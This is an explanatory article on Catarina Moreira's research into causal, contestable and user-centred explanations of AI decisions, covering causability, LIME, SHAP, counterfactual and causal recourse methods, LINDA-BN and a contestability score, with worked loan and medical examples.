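# Catarina Moreira's argument for causal, contestable and user-centred explanations of AI decisions

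## Moreira's position and the idea of causability

Catarina Moreira is a computer scientist at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) who works on explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the outputs of complex predictive models understandable to people. She and several groups of co-authors have argued that an explanation of an automated decision should give a person causal understanding of it, in a form that suits that person, so that they can judge the decision, trust it as far as it deserves, or challenge it. The argument relies on the concept of causability, which Andreas Holzinger, a specialist in medical informatics at the Medical University of Graz, and colleagues proposed in 2019.

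Moreira's early research was on how people make choices. For her doctorate at the University of Lisbon, she built a "quantum-like" Bayesian network, which uses the probability rules of quantum theory to predict choices that break the classical rules. She defended the thesis in December 2017, taught at the University of Leicester until 2019, and then moved to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. These dates come from her QUT staff profile, *Catarina Pinto Moreira*, which lists her as an adjunct associate professor. At QUT she co-founded a laboratory for explainable AI. By December 2023, when she taught a course at the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH Asia, she had joined the Human Technology Institute at UTS. In a staff interview dated 25 June, UTS (2024) describes her as lead research scientist of Thrive, a programme on what helps pupils finish school well. *Bayesian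 causal discovery for policy decision making*, by Moreira, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), lists the same institute as her affiliation.

### Black boxes and post hoc explanations

*An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2020) defines a black box as a machine learning model whose workings an observer does not know or cannot understand. Deep neural networks are the standard example. An engineer can print out every number inside one and still not know why it flagged a particular scan. This matters because a model can be right for bad reasons. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) mentions deep learning models for X-rays that had learned to detect a metal token technicians use when taking the images, so the predictions depended partly on the token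 as well as on the patient's body.

A bank or hospital that wants reasons can choose a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, whose steps people can follow. Alternatively, it can use a second program to extract a post hoc explanation from the black box after training. Post hoc methods are practical because most of them work on any model already in use, and both the 2020 paper and the 2021 review concentrate on them. LIME and SHAP dominate the literature. Both score how much each input contributed to a prediction, which is called feature importance, but their scores measure different things.

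Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. The average applicant scores 60%. One applicant, with an income of $12,000 and large debts, scores 30%, and the bank turns her down.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates many slightly altered copies of this applicant, such as some with a little more income or a little less debt. It runs the bank's model on every copy and then fits a simple model, often a linear regression, to the results. The fit gives more weight to copies close to the real applicant, and a penalty limits the number of features in the simple model. The simple model's slopes are the explanation. They might show that, for people very like her, each extra $1,000 of income adds three points to the score and each extra $1,000 of debt subtracts one. These slopes apply only to applicants similar to her and could be quite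 different for a millionaire.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. It treats the prediction as the game and the applicant's feature values as the players, and divides among them the gap of minus 30 points between her score (30%) and the average (60%). Suppose the model would predict 40% given only her income and 55% given only her debts. Income then lowers her score by 20 points if it enters the calculation first (from 60 to 40) and by 25 if it enters second (from 55 to 30), so its Shapley value is the mean of the two changes, minus 22.5. The same calculation for debt gives minus 7.5. The two values add up to the full gap of minus 30 points, as one of SHAP's fairness conditions requires.

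A counterfactual explanation would help the applicant decide what to do next more than either list of scores, because it shows which change to the inputs would have changed the decision. Both the 2020 paper and the 2021 review give the example of a refused borrower who learns that she would have got the loan if her income had exceeded $15,000. Moreira and colleagues also favoured counterfactuals because they show what the black box itself returns for the altered inputs, whereas LIME relies on an approximation of the black box that may be poor.

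In their usual form, all of these methods describe the bank's model, not the applicant's life. If she raises her income by changing employer, she may lose her long service, which also counts in her favour. LIME slopes, Shapley values and ordinary counterfactuals do not account for this effect, which is why a causal explanation matters here.

### What causability measures

Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, define causability as the extent to which an explanation of a statement gives a human expert "a specified level of causal understanding with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a particular context of use. An effective explanation has an adequate level of detail, an efficient one takes as little of the expert's time and effort as possible, and a satisfying one serves the decision the expert has to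 make. The term is modelled on usability. Designers test how usable a product is, and Holzinger and his co-authors want comparable tests of how good an explanation is.

Causability is easy to confuse with causality and explainability. Causality is a relation in the world, such as a drug curing a patient, and it holds regardless of what anyone understands about it. Explainability, in the technical sense that Holzinger and colleagues give it, is a property of a system. A system is explainable if one can highlight the parts of the algorithm and its data representations that contributed to a prediction, which is roughly what LIME and SHAP are designed to do. Holzinger and colleagues call causability a property of a person, which is slightly loose, because their own definition rates an explanation. They seem to mean the explanation as a particular person receives it, so the same heat map over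 a scan could have high causability for a radiologist and almost none for the patient.

An example from liver pathology shows what they think is missing. They asked an experienced pathologist to justify a diagnosis of fatty liver inflammation, probably due to alcohol. He gave about a dozen findings, among them slightly widened and scarred portal fields, fat in an estimated 30% of the tissue, and ballooned liver cells with white blood cells around them. He weighed these findings using a causal model of liver disease that he acquired through training and experience, and another pathologist who shares that model can follow him. A program could in principle highlight the same regions on the slide, but most machine learning algorithms have no such model to refer to. They argue in the 2019 paper that measuring the causability of a machine's explanation requires either basing the explanation on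 a causal model or working out a mapping between the machine's representations and a human causal model.

Holzinger and colleagues adopt the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal understanding and attach a medical question to each. At the level of association, the question is what a feature on a slide indicates about a disease. At the level of intervention, it is whether a given treatment will cure the patient. At the level of counterfactuals, it is whether the treatment was what cured the patient. An explanation limited to the first level gives a doctor only correlations. Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, therefore wants interfaces that let medical experts ask the system "what-if" questions.

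Moreira and her co-authors use causability more broadly than it was originally defined. The 2019 paper defines it in terms of a human expert and specifies that it means explanation between peers, such as physicians reporting on a case. The 2021 review repeats this definition, including the expert, but then applies the idea to "users" and "decision-makers" in general and illustrates counterfactuals with a loan applicant. A measure for colleagues who share a causal model may not carry over to people who have none.

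### Three claims, stated with different directness

Moreira's position is that explanations should be causal, let people judge or contest a decision, and fit the user. Her texts do not support these three claims equally.

The first is the most explicit. In their review, Yu-Liang Chou and four co-authors, with Moreira listed second, write that, for explanations to reach a certain degree of human understandability, "causability should be a necessary condition". They present this as a hypothesis and use their survey of existing algorithms to motivate it. Speaking only for herself in the UTS interview, Moreira goes further and says that without the ability to compute or discover causality "we will never have true trustworthy AI".

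The second claim has two parts, that people should be able to judge a decision and that they should be able to contest it. Judging was a stated aim as early as 2020, when Moreira and colleagues wanted to help decision-makers "understand and scrutinize" predictions, and said that their interpretations could either reinforce a prediction or lead to complete distrust of it. They had in mind someone like the doctor or analyst who receives the prediction and must act on it. Contesting a decision falls to the patient or the borrower, and the early papers contain little about it. Chou and colleagues connect the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation with a growing demand for the ability to question machine learning systems, and their loan example concerns the person refused. In neither passage do they explain how someone would bring a challenge or who would hear it.

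The third claim corresponds to "human-centric", one of five properties that the 2021 review lists for a system that promotes causability. Such a system should adapt its explanations to the information needs of different users, since a doctor wants different things from an explanation than a general user does. Chou and colleagues describe this adaptation as crucial and as missing from the literature. The same idea appeared in passing in 2020, in a remark that an ordinary person might be content with a small diagram of the main influences on a diagnosis, while a medical doctor would probably want to explore further. In the 2024 interview, Moreira traces her interest in human-centred AI to volunteer work in Portugal, where a small boy surrounded by toys and robots wanted only for her to read him a book, though this story is about technology in general and does not mention explanations.

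### From dependencies to causes

Moreira did not demand causality from the start, at least not in its later form. In a July 2020 paper, Moreira and colleagues set out to show not only which features contributed to a prediction but why they did. Their method, LINDA-BN, fits a small network of probabilities around a single prediction, so the "why" consists of statistical dependencies between the features and the prediction. They warned that people tend to read certain network structures as cause and effect when, statistically, these structures imply no such thing. They also cited the 2019 article by Holzinger's group, but for its definition of explainability.

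Their view of counterfactuals was also less favourable at that stage. A counterfactual explanation, they wrote, is useful but does not explain why the model made its prediction, because it describes a hypothetical case in which the model would have returned something else. Eight months later, in the review of March 2021, Chou and colleagues still granted that counterfactuals show what to change rather than why the outcome occurred, but they now required a causability system to produce counterfactuals grounded in a formal theory of causality. The need for that formal grounding was the review's main novelty, and few of the algorithms it covered met the requirement. In the same year Moreira won a $10,000 grant from QUT's Centre for Data Science to investigate causality in explainable AI, and another of the same size for work on persuasive AI techniques.

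Moreira told a UTS interviewer in June 2024 that she had felt she "was hitting a wall" with this problem. The interviewer reports that she had moved from Brisbane to Sydney to learn the mathematics of causality. Her new work, part of a research programme called Thrive, was on causal discovery, the attempt to infer from data which factors influence which others. UTS says Thrive combines new causal machine learning methods and long-running datasets with the knowledge of communities, including children, about what keeps pupils in New South Wales from finishing school well.

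The first published results, from March 2025, differ quite a bit from the earlier papers. Moreira and colleagues took 20,890 observations of about 10,000 Australian children, reduced them to twelve yes-or-no variables, and estimated which networks of influence were most probable. In the most probable network, frequent absence from school depends directly on how much the child enjoys school, with health, sleep, the parents' employment and the family's finances further upstream. An ordinary logistic regression on the same data also linked absence to television watching and heavy drinking by a parent, but neither lies on a path to absence in the network. The five most probable networks are very similar and together account for 80% of the probability. Moreira and colleagues conclude that programmes to make school more enjoyable are unlikely to have a lasting effect unless someone also addresses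 these upstream causes.

Moreira and colleagues use a causal model instead of a neural network in this study, so there is no black box to explain. They mention neural networks only to say that they lack the transparency and causal insight that policy needs. Their readers are policymakers, not people who have received an automated decision. The 2025 paper still reflects the conviction that people need causes, but it concerns causes in the world, whereas in the 2024 interview Moreira spoke of the causality in how a machine reaches its decisions and of how to communicate it to humans. Success in explaining causes in the world does not guarantee success in explaining a machine's decisions. Moreira did not give up the older subject, since an online bibliography, *Catarina Moreira*, lists a 2025 article on guidelines for evaluating explainable AI.

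The 2025 paper also discusses the difficulty of identifying causes more openly than the review does. Observational data alone cannot separate causation from association, so Moreira and colleagues say that their network only suggests causal relations. In a test on artificial data with five variables, where they knew the true network, they found 19 others that were about as probable, often with some of the arrows reversed. They write that policymakers need expert knowledge or data from actual interventions to choose between such networks.

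## Why explanations should be causal

Chou and colleagues argue that explanations should be causal because people understand events through their causes. They say most post hoc methods instead compute correlations between a model's inputs and its predictions, which can mislead people who rely on the resulting explanations. They conclude that explanations need a formal theory of causality, such as Judea Pearl's, to avoid this.

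Chou and colleagues first cite psychological work suggesting that people build mental models from very few examples and think in terms of cause and effect, not strict probabilities. Citing a 2019 survey by Tim Miller, they add that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else, and that a few selected causes can be enough for them. It does not follow that causal information leads to better decisions, and the experiments Chou and colleagues mention on that question gave mixed results.

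In the second step, which concerns methods like LIME, Chou and colleagues object that LIME's simple model captures which features go together with which predictions but misses the mechanism behind them. The third step is the claim that such explanations can be "sub-optimal or even erroneous", for which they cite a 2020 study by Richens, Lee and Johri. That study used causal machine learning to make medical diagnoses more accurate, so it only indirectly supports the claim about explanations.

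The fourth step uses Pearl's theory, whose main tool is the structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each one is determined by its causes. To predict the effect of an intervention, one sets a variable to a chosen value, ignores the equation that normally determines it, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

### A refused loan, calculated twice

Suppose a lender scores each applicant by adding her income to twice her savings, both in thousands of dollars, and approves the loan if the score reaches 100. Savings equal a quarter of income, because people who earn more save more. An applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 15 scores 90, so the lender refuses her.

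A standard counterfactual method might change her income and keep her savings fixed. She then needs an income of 70, because 70 + 2 × 15 = 100. A structural causal model includes the equation savings = 0.25 × income, so a rise in income also raises savings. The condition for approval becomes 1.5 × income ≥ 100, so an income of about 66.7 is enough.

Real people rarely fit such an equation exactly, and Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals allows for this. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) describes its three stages: abduction, action and prediction. Take another applicant with an income of 60 but savings of only 12. Abduction infers from her data what is particular to her, in this case that she saves 3 less than the equation predicts. Action sets her income to a new value. Prediction recalculates her savings, keeping the shortfall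 of 3. She needs an income of about 70.7, whereas the method that holds savings fixed would give 76.

The standard answer is too demanding for both applicants, but it can also be too lenient. If the better-paid job were in an expensive city, and each extra $1,000 of income reduced the first applicant's savings by $250, she would need an income of 80. At the recommended 70, she would score only 95 and the lender would refuse her again.

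This kind of advice is called recourse, meaning actions a person can take to get a better decision. A causal recourse method searches for the actions that would lead to approval with the least effort, using the causal model to work out their side effects. For the first applicant, it would compare earning 6.7 more with saving 5 more, either of which would bring her total to 100.

### Few algorithms use a causal model

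Chou and colleagues searched three databases, Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Web of Science, to find out how many existing algorithms could make such calculations. Their figures for each database add up to 5,545 records after duplicates and incomplete entries were removed. They then used a topic model, which groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, and kept the topics on explainability and causality and on the human side of explanation. They left out a topic on explainable AI in healthcare, which is odd because the review is so concerned with medicine. They selected 240 of the remaining 3,918 records by hand. They acknowledge that other databases might have added papers, and they did not follow up the references in the papers they found.

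Moreira and her colleagues sorted the counterfactual algorithms into seven families. Their table has 25 entries, although they give totals of 26 and 18 elsewhere in the article.

| Family | How it finds a counterfactual | Algorithms | Marked causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-centric | Looks for the closest case with a different prediction | 6 | 0 |
| Probabilistic-centric | Uses a probability model, for example of which cases are likely | 7 | 1 |
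| Constraint-centric | Solves for a case that meets stated constraints | 3 | 0 |
| Genetic-centric | Mutates and recombines candidate cases | 3 | 0 |
| Regression-centric | Uses the weights of a fitted regression, as LIME does | 3 | 0 |
| Game-theory-centric | Uses Shapley values, as SHAP does | 2 | 0 |
| Case-based reasoning | Adapts a stored counterfactual from a similar case | 1 | 0 |

The exception is Recourse, by Amir-Hossein Karimi and co-authors, which treats a person's actions as interventions in a structural causal model.

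The method that Sandra Wachter and co-authors published in 2018 shows what the others lack. It searches for a new input x′ that makes the following sum small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the black-box model, y′ is the desired output and x is the original input. The squared term shrinks as the model's output approaches the desired one. The distance d adds up the changes to all the features, each divided by that feature's typical spread so that years and dollars are comparable. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The formula doesn't represent how one feature affects another, so the search can pair a higher income with unchanged savings.

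Chou and colleagues conclude in their abstract that algorithms without a causal theory "cannot" promote causability, but in the body of the article they write that these algorithms "might not". The table supports only the weaker wording, because it classifies algorithms by the theory behind them and contains no measurements of what users understood.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

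The loan example also points to the main objection to the argument, because both answers are true. An applicant with an income of 70 and savings of 15 would get the loan, and so would one with 66.7 and 16.7. The figure of 70 comes from applying the lender's rule with only income changed. The figure of 66.7 also accounts for how this applicant's savings would change if they earned more, so calculating it requires knowledge of how people save.

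Moreira and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a counterfactual is always truthful to the underlying model. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 claim that most of the algorithms provide "spurious correlations". A correlation between two things is usually called spurious if changing one would not change the other. Counterfactual methods change the input and check that the output changes with it.

The philosopher Sam Baron (2023) replies directly to the review in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*. He distinguishes the causes of a model's output from the causes in the world that the model represents, and considers only the first. He uses the philosopher James Woodward's test, under which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y while every other variable stays fixed at some value. Raising the applicant's income to 70 with savings fixed at 15 turns a refusal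 into an approval, so income is a direct cause of the lender's decision. This test requires holding savings fixed, the same step that produced the poor advice.

Baron therefore concludes that standard counterfactuals can give people causal understanding of a model but do not reliably reveal all the causes. In the loan example, suppose the lender also deducts 5 points from anyone who lives in a certain district, and an applicant there has an income of 65 and savings of 15. She scores 90. Moving house would raise her score only to 95, which is still too low, so a method that looks for single changes would list income and savings but not the district. Yet for a neighbour with an income of 70 and the same savings, the district alone would decide the outcome. Baron proposes supplementing counterfactuals with a fuller causal analysis of the model.

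Similarly, *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues from the philosophy of science that a satisfactory explanation needs a causal equation as well as the counterfactuals it supports. An applicant who knows only that 70 would have been enough cannot tell what she would need if her savings were 18. With the lender's rule, she could calculate that she would need 64.

Causes in the world matter when people want to act. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) observes that people increasingly use machine learning to predict the results of actions, and argues that explanations must be causal to guide action reliably. Carloni and colleagues, who reviewed 51 publications, also favour building explainable AI on causality. They note that "counterfactual" in explainable AI usually means a small change in the input that alters the prediction, whereas in Pearl's theory it means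 what would have happened in the world had something been different.

They illustrate the difference with two cases from Zednik and Boelsen. A bank's model decides who gets a loan, so anything that changes the model's output also changes the real outcome. A diabetes model only estimates a risk, and a patient who loses weight might lower the estimate without lowering the risk. Carloni and colleagues call counterfactuals "perfect guides to causal inference" in the bank's case. This seems too strong, because an applicant who knows the bank's rule still has to find out how a higher income would affect her savings.

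The review's argument thus proves different things depending on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know why the model refused her needs to know the causes inside it, and existing counterfactual methods supply at least some of them. Someone who wants to change her situation also needs to know the causes in the world, as does a doctor who wants to check a model's reasons against the disease. Chou and colleagues base their argument mainly on understanding, but the need for a causal model of the world is much clearer for action.

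### Close counterfactuals can be absurd

In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI* (2022, with a journal version in 2024), Moreira, Chou and colleagues tested four of the instance-centric algorithms: Wachter's method, Prototype, Growing Spheres and DiCE. They trained a decision tree, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and a neural network on each of five public datasets, covering income, credit, criminal reoffending, diabetes and breast cancer. For each model they drew 20 test cases and ran each algorithm five times on every case. For the three datasets that mix numbers with categories, they report results only for DiCE and Prototype.

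Growing Spheres produced the counterfactuals closest to the original cases. With the neural network for diabetes, its average distance was 0.31, against 0.73 for DiCE and 5.79 for Wachter's method. Wachter's method had the largest distance even though its formula is designed to keep the distance small, and it changed all eight features every time.

Moreira and colleagues traced one patient through the diabetes decision tree and found that closeness did not make the results sensible. She was 34 and had been pregnant seven times, and the tree classified her as diabetic. According to Growing Spheres, she would not have diabetes if she were five years older. Wachter's method required her to be 47 years older, with ten more pregnancies and a body mass index of 67. Moreira and colleagues conclude that proximity is a poor measure of an explanation's quality unless the algorithm also ensures plausibility,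 which means not altering features that a person cannot change. They add that people should inspect the decision paths for signs of bias. They rated DiCE best overall because it lets the user keep features such as age fixed.

According to DiCE, this patient would not have diabetes if her skin thickness fell from 33 to 9.9. Moreira and colleagues defend this by saying that skin thickness correlates with insulin resistance. That defence is weak by the standard of the 2021 review, because thinner skin would not cure her. Locking age rules out an impossible change, but it does not show which possible changes would work. The benchmark included no causal algorithm, so it does not show whether a causal model would have done better.

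Requiring explanations to be plausible can also hide faults in a model. If a model treats older patients as healthier, the absurd counterfactual exposes this, and locking the age feature would conceal it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Altmeyer (2026) warns that a narrow focus on plausible explanations can lead people to trust untrustworthy systems. Altmeyer puts faithfulness to the model first, then uses faithful explanations during training so that the model learns to produce plausible ones.

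The benchmark's finding that the type of model had no significant effect on the counterfactuals is less secure. Moreira and colleagues explain the result by saying that counterfactuals are always faithful to the model, but counterfactuals faithful to three different models should differ wherever the models do. On the breast cancer data, the average distance for Growing Spheres was 0.13 with the decision tree and 1.04 with the neural network. But Prototype and Wachter's method each had the same average distance, to two decimal places, with all three models, which is surprising if the two methods were following the models closely.

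### Rudin's alternative

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Chou and colleagues cite her point that post hoc methods approximate a black box without reflecting its real mechanism, but they call for better post hoc explanations. Her criticism applies more strongly to LIME than to counterfactuals, which use the black box's actual outputs.

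The benchmark happens to include some evidence on what a switch would cost in accuracy.

| Dataset | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 79% | 73% |
| Breast cancer | 96% | 97% |
| Income | 82% | 85% |
| Criminal reoffending | 73% | 81% |
| Credit | 68% | 77% |

These comparisons are rough because Moreira and colleagues aimed for models of similar performance and some test sets were small. Still, a hospital would have lost no performance by using the tree for diabetes, while a bank might hesitate to lose nine percentage points.

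A transparent model doesn't answer every question about causes either. The lender's rule in the loan example is very simple, but the applicant cannot tell from it whether she needs an income of 70 or 66.7. Carloni and colleagues describe work that would combine the two approaches by building the predictive model on a causal structure, which makes it interpretable from the start. Moreira's 2025 study of school absence, which used a causal network and no black box, is close to this idea.

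### What causal methods can do by 2026

All causal advice depends on having the right causal model. Chou and colleagues concede that learning one from observational data is very hard and remains an open problem. Carloni and colleagues add that it may require assumptions that are hard to check, such as the absence of a hidden common cause. Mistakes about which variable causes the other can change the advice. If income and savings rose together only because savings generate income through interest, a pay rise would not raise savings, and the applicant would need 70 after all. The same problem with direction arose in Moreira's 2025 test on artificial data.

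This difficulty applies to causes in the world. Anyone who can run a model can change its inputs and record what happens, so finding causes inside the model does not depend on observational data.

Karimi's Recourse also offers a partial answer when the causal equations describing the world are uncertain. One of its methods averages over many possible equations. Another assumes nothing about their form and estimates the average effect of an action. Suppose the lender knew only that each extra $1,000 of income adds between $150 and $350 to savings. An income of 67.7 would then be enough anywhere in that range. On artificial data, these methods gave more reliable recommendations than methods that ignored the uncertainty, although this does not show how well they would work for real borrowers.

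Other researchers have extended the approach with software that works when given a suitable causal model. Carloni and colleagues describe LEWIS, which searches for the smallest changes to features a person can control that would probably lead to the desired decision. ImageCFGen applies Pearl's three stages to pictures, so that changing one attribute also updates the attributes that depend on it. Causal Shapley values divide a prediction among its features based on the causal relations between them.

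The assumptions behind these tools were still under discussion in late 2026. In *A few recommendations on the Slides*, Kalampalikis (2026) asks students in a German master's seminar on causal explainable AI whether these assumptions are realistic. One example is the assumption that features are independent, which many explanation methods make to save computing time. In the loan case, that assumption would ignore the link between income and savings.

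Baron now leads a project to turn his proposal into working software. The University of Melbourne's *An interventionist approach to explainable AI* describes plans to build explanations on Woodward's theory and compare how people perceive these explanations with how they perceive ordinary counterfactuals. Participants in an online survey will rate how helpful, trustworthy, informative and understandable the outputs are. Such ratings mostly measure the feeling of understanding, which Baron's 2023 article distinguished from having true beliefs about causes.

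## Explanations that let people judge, trust or contest a decision

An explanation can help someone judge whether a particular prediction is reliable, decide how much to trust a system in general, or challenge a decision. The same explanation may serve one purpose well and another badly. *Interactive Explanations for Contestable AI* (Toni, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a woman a mortgage because she has taken career breaks. The counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the mortgage without them. She replies that the breaks were maternity leave and asks whether the model is biased.

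This explanation is useless as advice because the applicant cannot undo the leave, but it gives her a reason to challenge the refusal. A bank employee would learn very little from it about whether she would repay. The employee might prefer a note that the model returns the same answer for nearly all similar applicants. That note could be correct and still not help the applicant, since a biased model can be perfectly consistent.

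A person's trust in a system covers many predictions. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) describe how people misuse a technology they trust too much and stop using one they trust too little. They recommend trust that matches what the system can do, and they treat the questionnaire answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign. Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, so the right overall level of trust is not enough. Suppose a model is right 74% of the time and a doctor follows it in a random 74% of cases. Her trust matches its accuracy, but she still follows about 74% of its mistakes. To do better, she needs a way to tell the right predictions from the wrong ones.

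### LINDA-BN and its four rules

Moreira and her co-authors tried to provide this in 2020 with LINDA-BN (Local Interpretation-Driven Abstract Bayesian Network), which builds a Bayesian network for a single prediction. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows link variables that depend directly on each other. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

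LINDA-BN assumes that every feature runs from 0 to 1. By default, it makes 300 altered copies of the case, drawing each feature at random from within 0.1 of its real value, so an income of 0.52 could become anything from 0.42 to 0.62. The black box then classifies the copies. LINDA-BN sorts each feature's values into four bands and uses greedy hill climbing to search for a network that fits the copies and their predicted classes. This method changes one arrow at a time and keeps the changes that improve the network's score.

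A network with dozens of variables is unreadable, so when there are more than ten, LINDA-BN shows only the Markov blanket of the predicted class. The blanket consists of the variables with arrows to the class (its parents), the variables the class has arrows to (its children), and the children's other parents. Once these values are known, the rest of the network adds no information about the class. In one breast cancer case, the blanket contained six of the 30 features.

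The user then compares the network with four patterns.

| Rule | Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. High confidence | Arrows run from features to the class, and nearly all copies get the original prediction | The network supports the prediction |
| 2. Unreliable | No feature has a link to the class | The prediction is wrong |
| 3. Contrast effect | Most copies get the opposite prediction | The case is near the decision boundary, so the user should check the features |
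| 4. Uncertainty | The copies favour the original prediction, but not clearly | The user should check the features |

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant and also refuses 294 of her 300 copies. The network gives "refused" a probability of about 98%, which fits rule 1. If the model refused 165 copies (55%), rule 4 would apply, and if it refused 120 (40%), rule 3 would apply.

In the 2021 review, Chou and colleagues state that LINDA-BN "is not causal" and that further research is needed to establish whether such networks can be turned into structural causal models. The rules do not require a causal model, because a user can learn that a prediction is unstable without knowing what causes what.

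### What the rules caught

Moreira and colleagues tested LINDA-BN on two neural networks, one for diabetes (74% accuracy) and one for breast cancer (98%). For the diabetes test set, they report how often each rule applied to correct and incorrect predictions. The incorrect predictions are false positives, people without diabetes whom the model classified as diabetic, and false negatives, diabetic patients whom it missed.

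| Rule | True positives | True negatives | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. High confidence | 76% | 96% | 57% | 86% |
| 2. Unreliable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. Contrast effect | 18% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| 4. Uncertainty | 6% | 4% | 29% | 14% |

The high-confidence rule covered most of the model's mistakes as well as most of its correct predictions. The published figures are percentages, but they fit a test set of 81 people, with 33 true positives, 27 true negatives, 14 false positives and 7 false negatives. On those numbers, the rule labelled 65 predictions "high confidence", including 14 of the model's 21 mistakes. The other 51 were correct, so a high-confidence prediction was right 78% of the time, compared with 74% for all predictions. The label would have given a doctor little extra reason to rely on the model.

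Moreira and colleagues write that rule 3 mostly coincides with misclassifications. But in the reconstructed numbers for this test set, it applied to a larger share of true positives than of false positives, and to no false negatives. Rule 4 was more useful, since the same numbers show that it flagged eight people and the model was wrong about five of them.

The breast cancer results were also mixed. Every false positive in the training and test data fell under rule 1. Two-thirds of the false negatives in the training data fell under rule 3, which is encouraging, but judging by the percentages, this was probably only four cases out of six.

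These results make sense because the rules measure how close a case is to the black box's decision boundary, where its prediction changes. A mistake far from the boundary looks just like a correct prediction. The labels also depend on how far LINDA-BN alters the copies. In the diabetes data, a very small range put 92% of cases under rule 1, while a range of half the scale put almost 80% under rule 4. Moreira and colleagues chose 0.1 because it gave confident interpretations and still flagged some possible errors, but another choice would have given many patients a different label.

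Rule 2 never applied at that range. It appeared only above 0.2, and only in the diabetes data. The reasoning behind it is also doubtful. If the black box gives all 300 copies the same class, the class is constant and therefore statistically independent of every feature. The most stable prediction possible would then match the rule's pattern for an unreliable one.

The BIC score, which Moreira and colleagues describe as a common way to compare networks, shows why:

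score = log-likelihood − (log n / 2) × number of parameters

The log-likelihood measures how well the network fits the data, and n is the number of copies. With 300 copies, each extra parameter lowers the score by about 2.9 points. An arrow into a constant class cannot improve the fit, so a search that uses this score should leave the class unconnected. Moreira and colleagues support rule 2 with one misclassified diabetes case, found at a range of 0.25, which is not enough to show that independence usually indicates a mistake.

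### Moreira's later work on contesting

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) argues explicitly for contestability, which had been the least developed part of Moreira's position.

They define contestability as a property of AI systems that lets affected people challenge, scrutinise and influence a particular outcome or how the system makes future decisions. It focuses on action, whereas explainability focuses on understanding. They argue that people need explanations in order to object on good grounds, but that "without contestability, explanations remain passive information". They also treat recourse as only part of contestability. A borrower who raises her income after being refused a loan accepts the bank's rule, while one who contests the refusal says that the bank may have got it wrong.

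Their formal definition adds up three terms:

contestability = α × (explanation level) + β × (system level) + γ × (lowest success rate)

The explanation-level condition holds if every explanation gives each person some way, within their abilities, to challenge the decision. The system-level condition holds if, for each person, there is at least one case in which a challenge would succeed. The last term is the success rate of whoever fares worst, so good treatment of people with lawyers cannot make up for bad treatment of people without them. The numbers α, β and γ are weights. One weakness is that the formula does not distinguish justified challenges from unjustified ones, so a bank that gave in to every complaint would score very well.

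Moreira and colleagues propose a Contestability Assessment Score between 0 and 1. They illustrate it with a hospital system that uses deep learning to diagnose patients from chest X-rays and highlights the relevant parts of each image.

| Property | Weight | Hospital's marks | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
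| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |

The total is 0.551, even though patients cannot contest a diagnosis or formally appeal it. Because the score is a sum, strength in one area can make up for complete failure in another. A system that nobody could contest could still earn 0.59 from explainability, traceability, auditing and explanation quality. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the score relies on subjective assessments and may not suit every field.

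Causability also plays only a small part in the weights. Explanation quality, which they measure with a causability questionnaire from Holzinger's group, has a weight of only 0.07, and none of the eight properties concerns whether an explanation uses a causal model. Moreira's causal argument and her argument about contesting are therefore only loosely connected. This is consistent with the 2021 review, which called causability necessary for understanding, not for contesting.

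The type of model affects the score much more. A black box with post hoc explanations gets half marks for explainability and an intrinsically explainable model gets full marks, a difference of 0.15 in the score. Opening the hospital's system to patients as well as clinicians would add 0.06. This scoring is closer to Rudin's advice to use interpretable models than the 2021 review was. Moreira and colleagues estimate that one set of improvements would raise the hospital's score to 0.927. That figure includes the extra 0.15, even though none of the improvements they list replaces the deep learning model.

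### What a challenge needs besides an explanation

To challenge a decision successfully, a person needs grounds for objecting, evidence, and a reviewer with the power to change the outcome. Similarly, in Toni's account, the contested system needs methods of explanation and redress, and the person contesting it needs grounds. In the mortgage example, the explanation identifies the career breaks, but the applicant has to point out that they were maternity leave. To show that the model disadvantages women in general, she would probably need data about other applicants, which the bank holds. Even then, she would need someone at the bank who can reverse the refusal.

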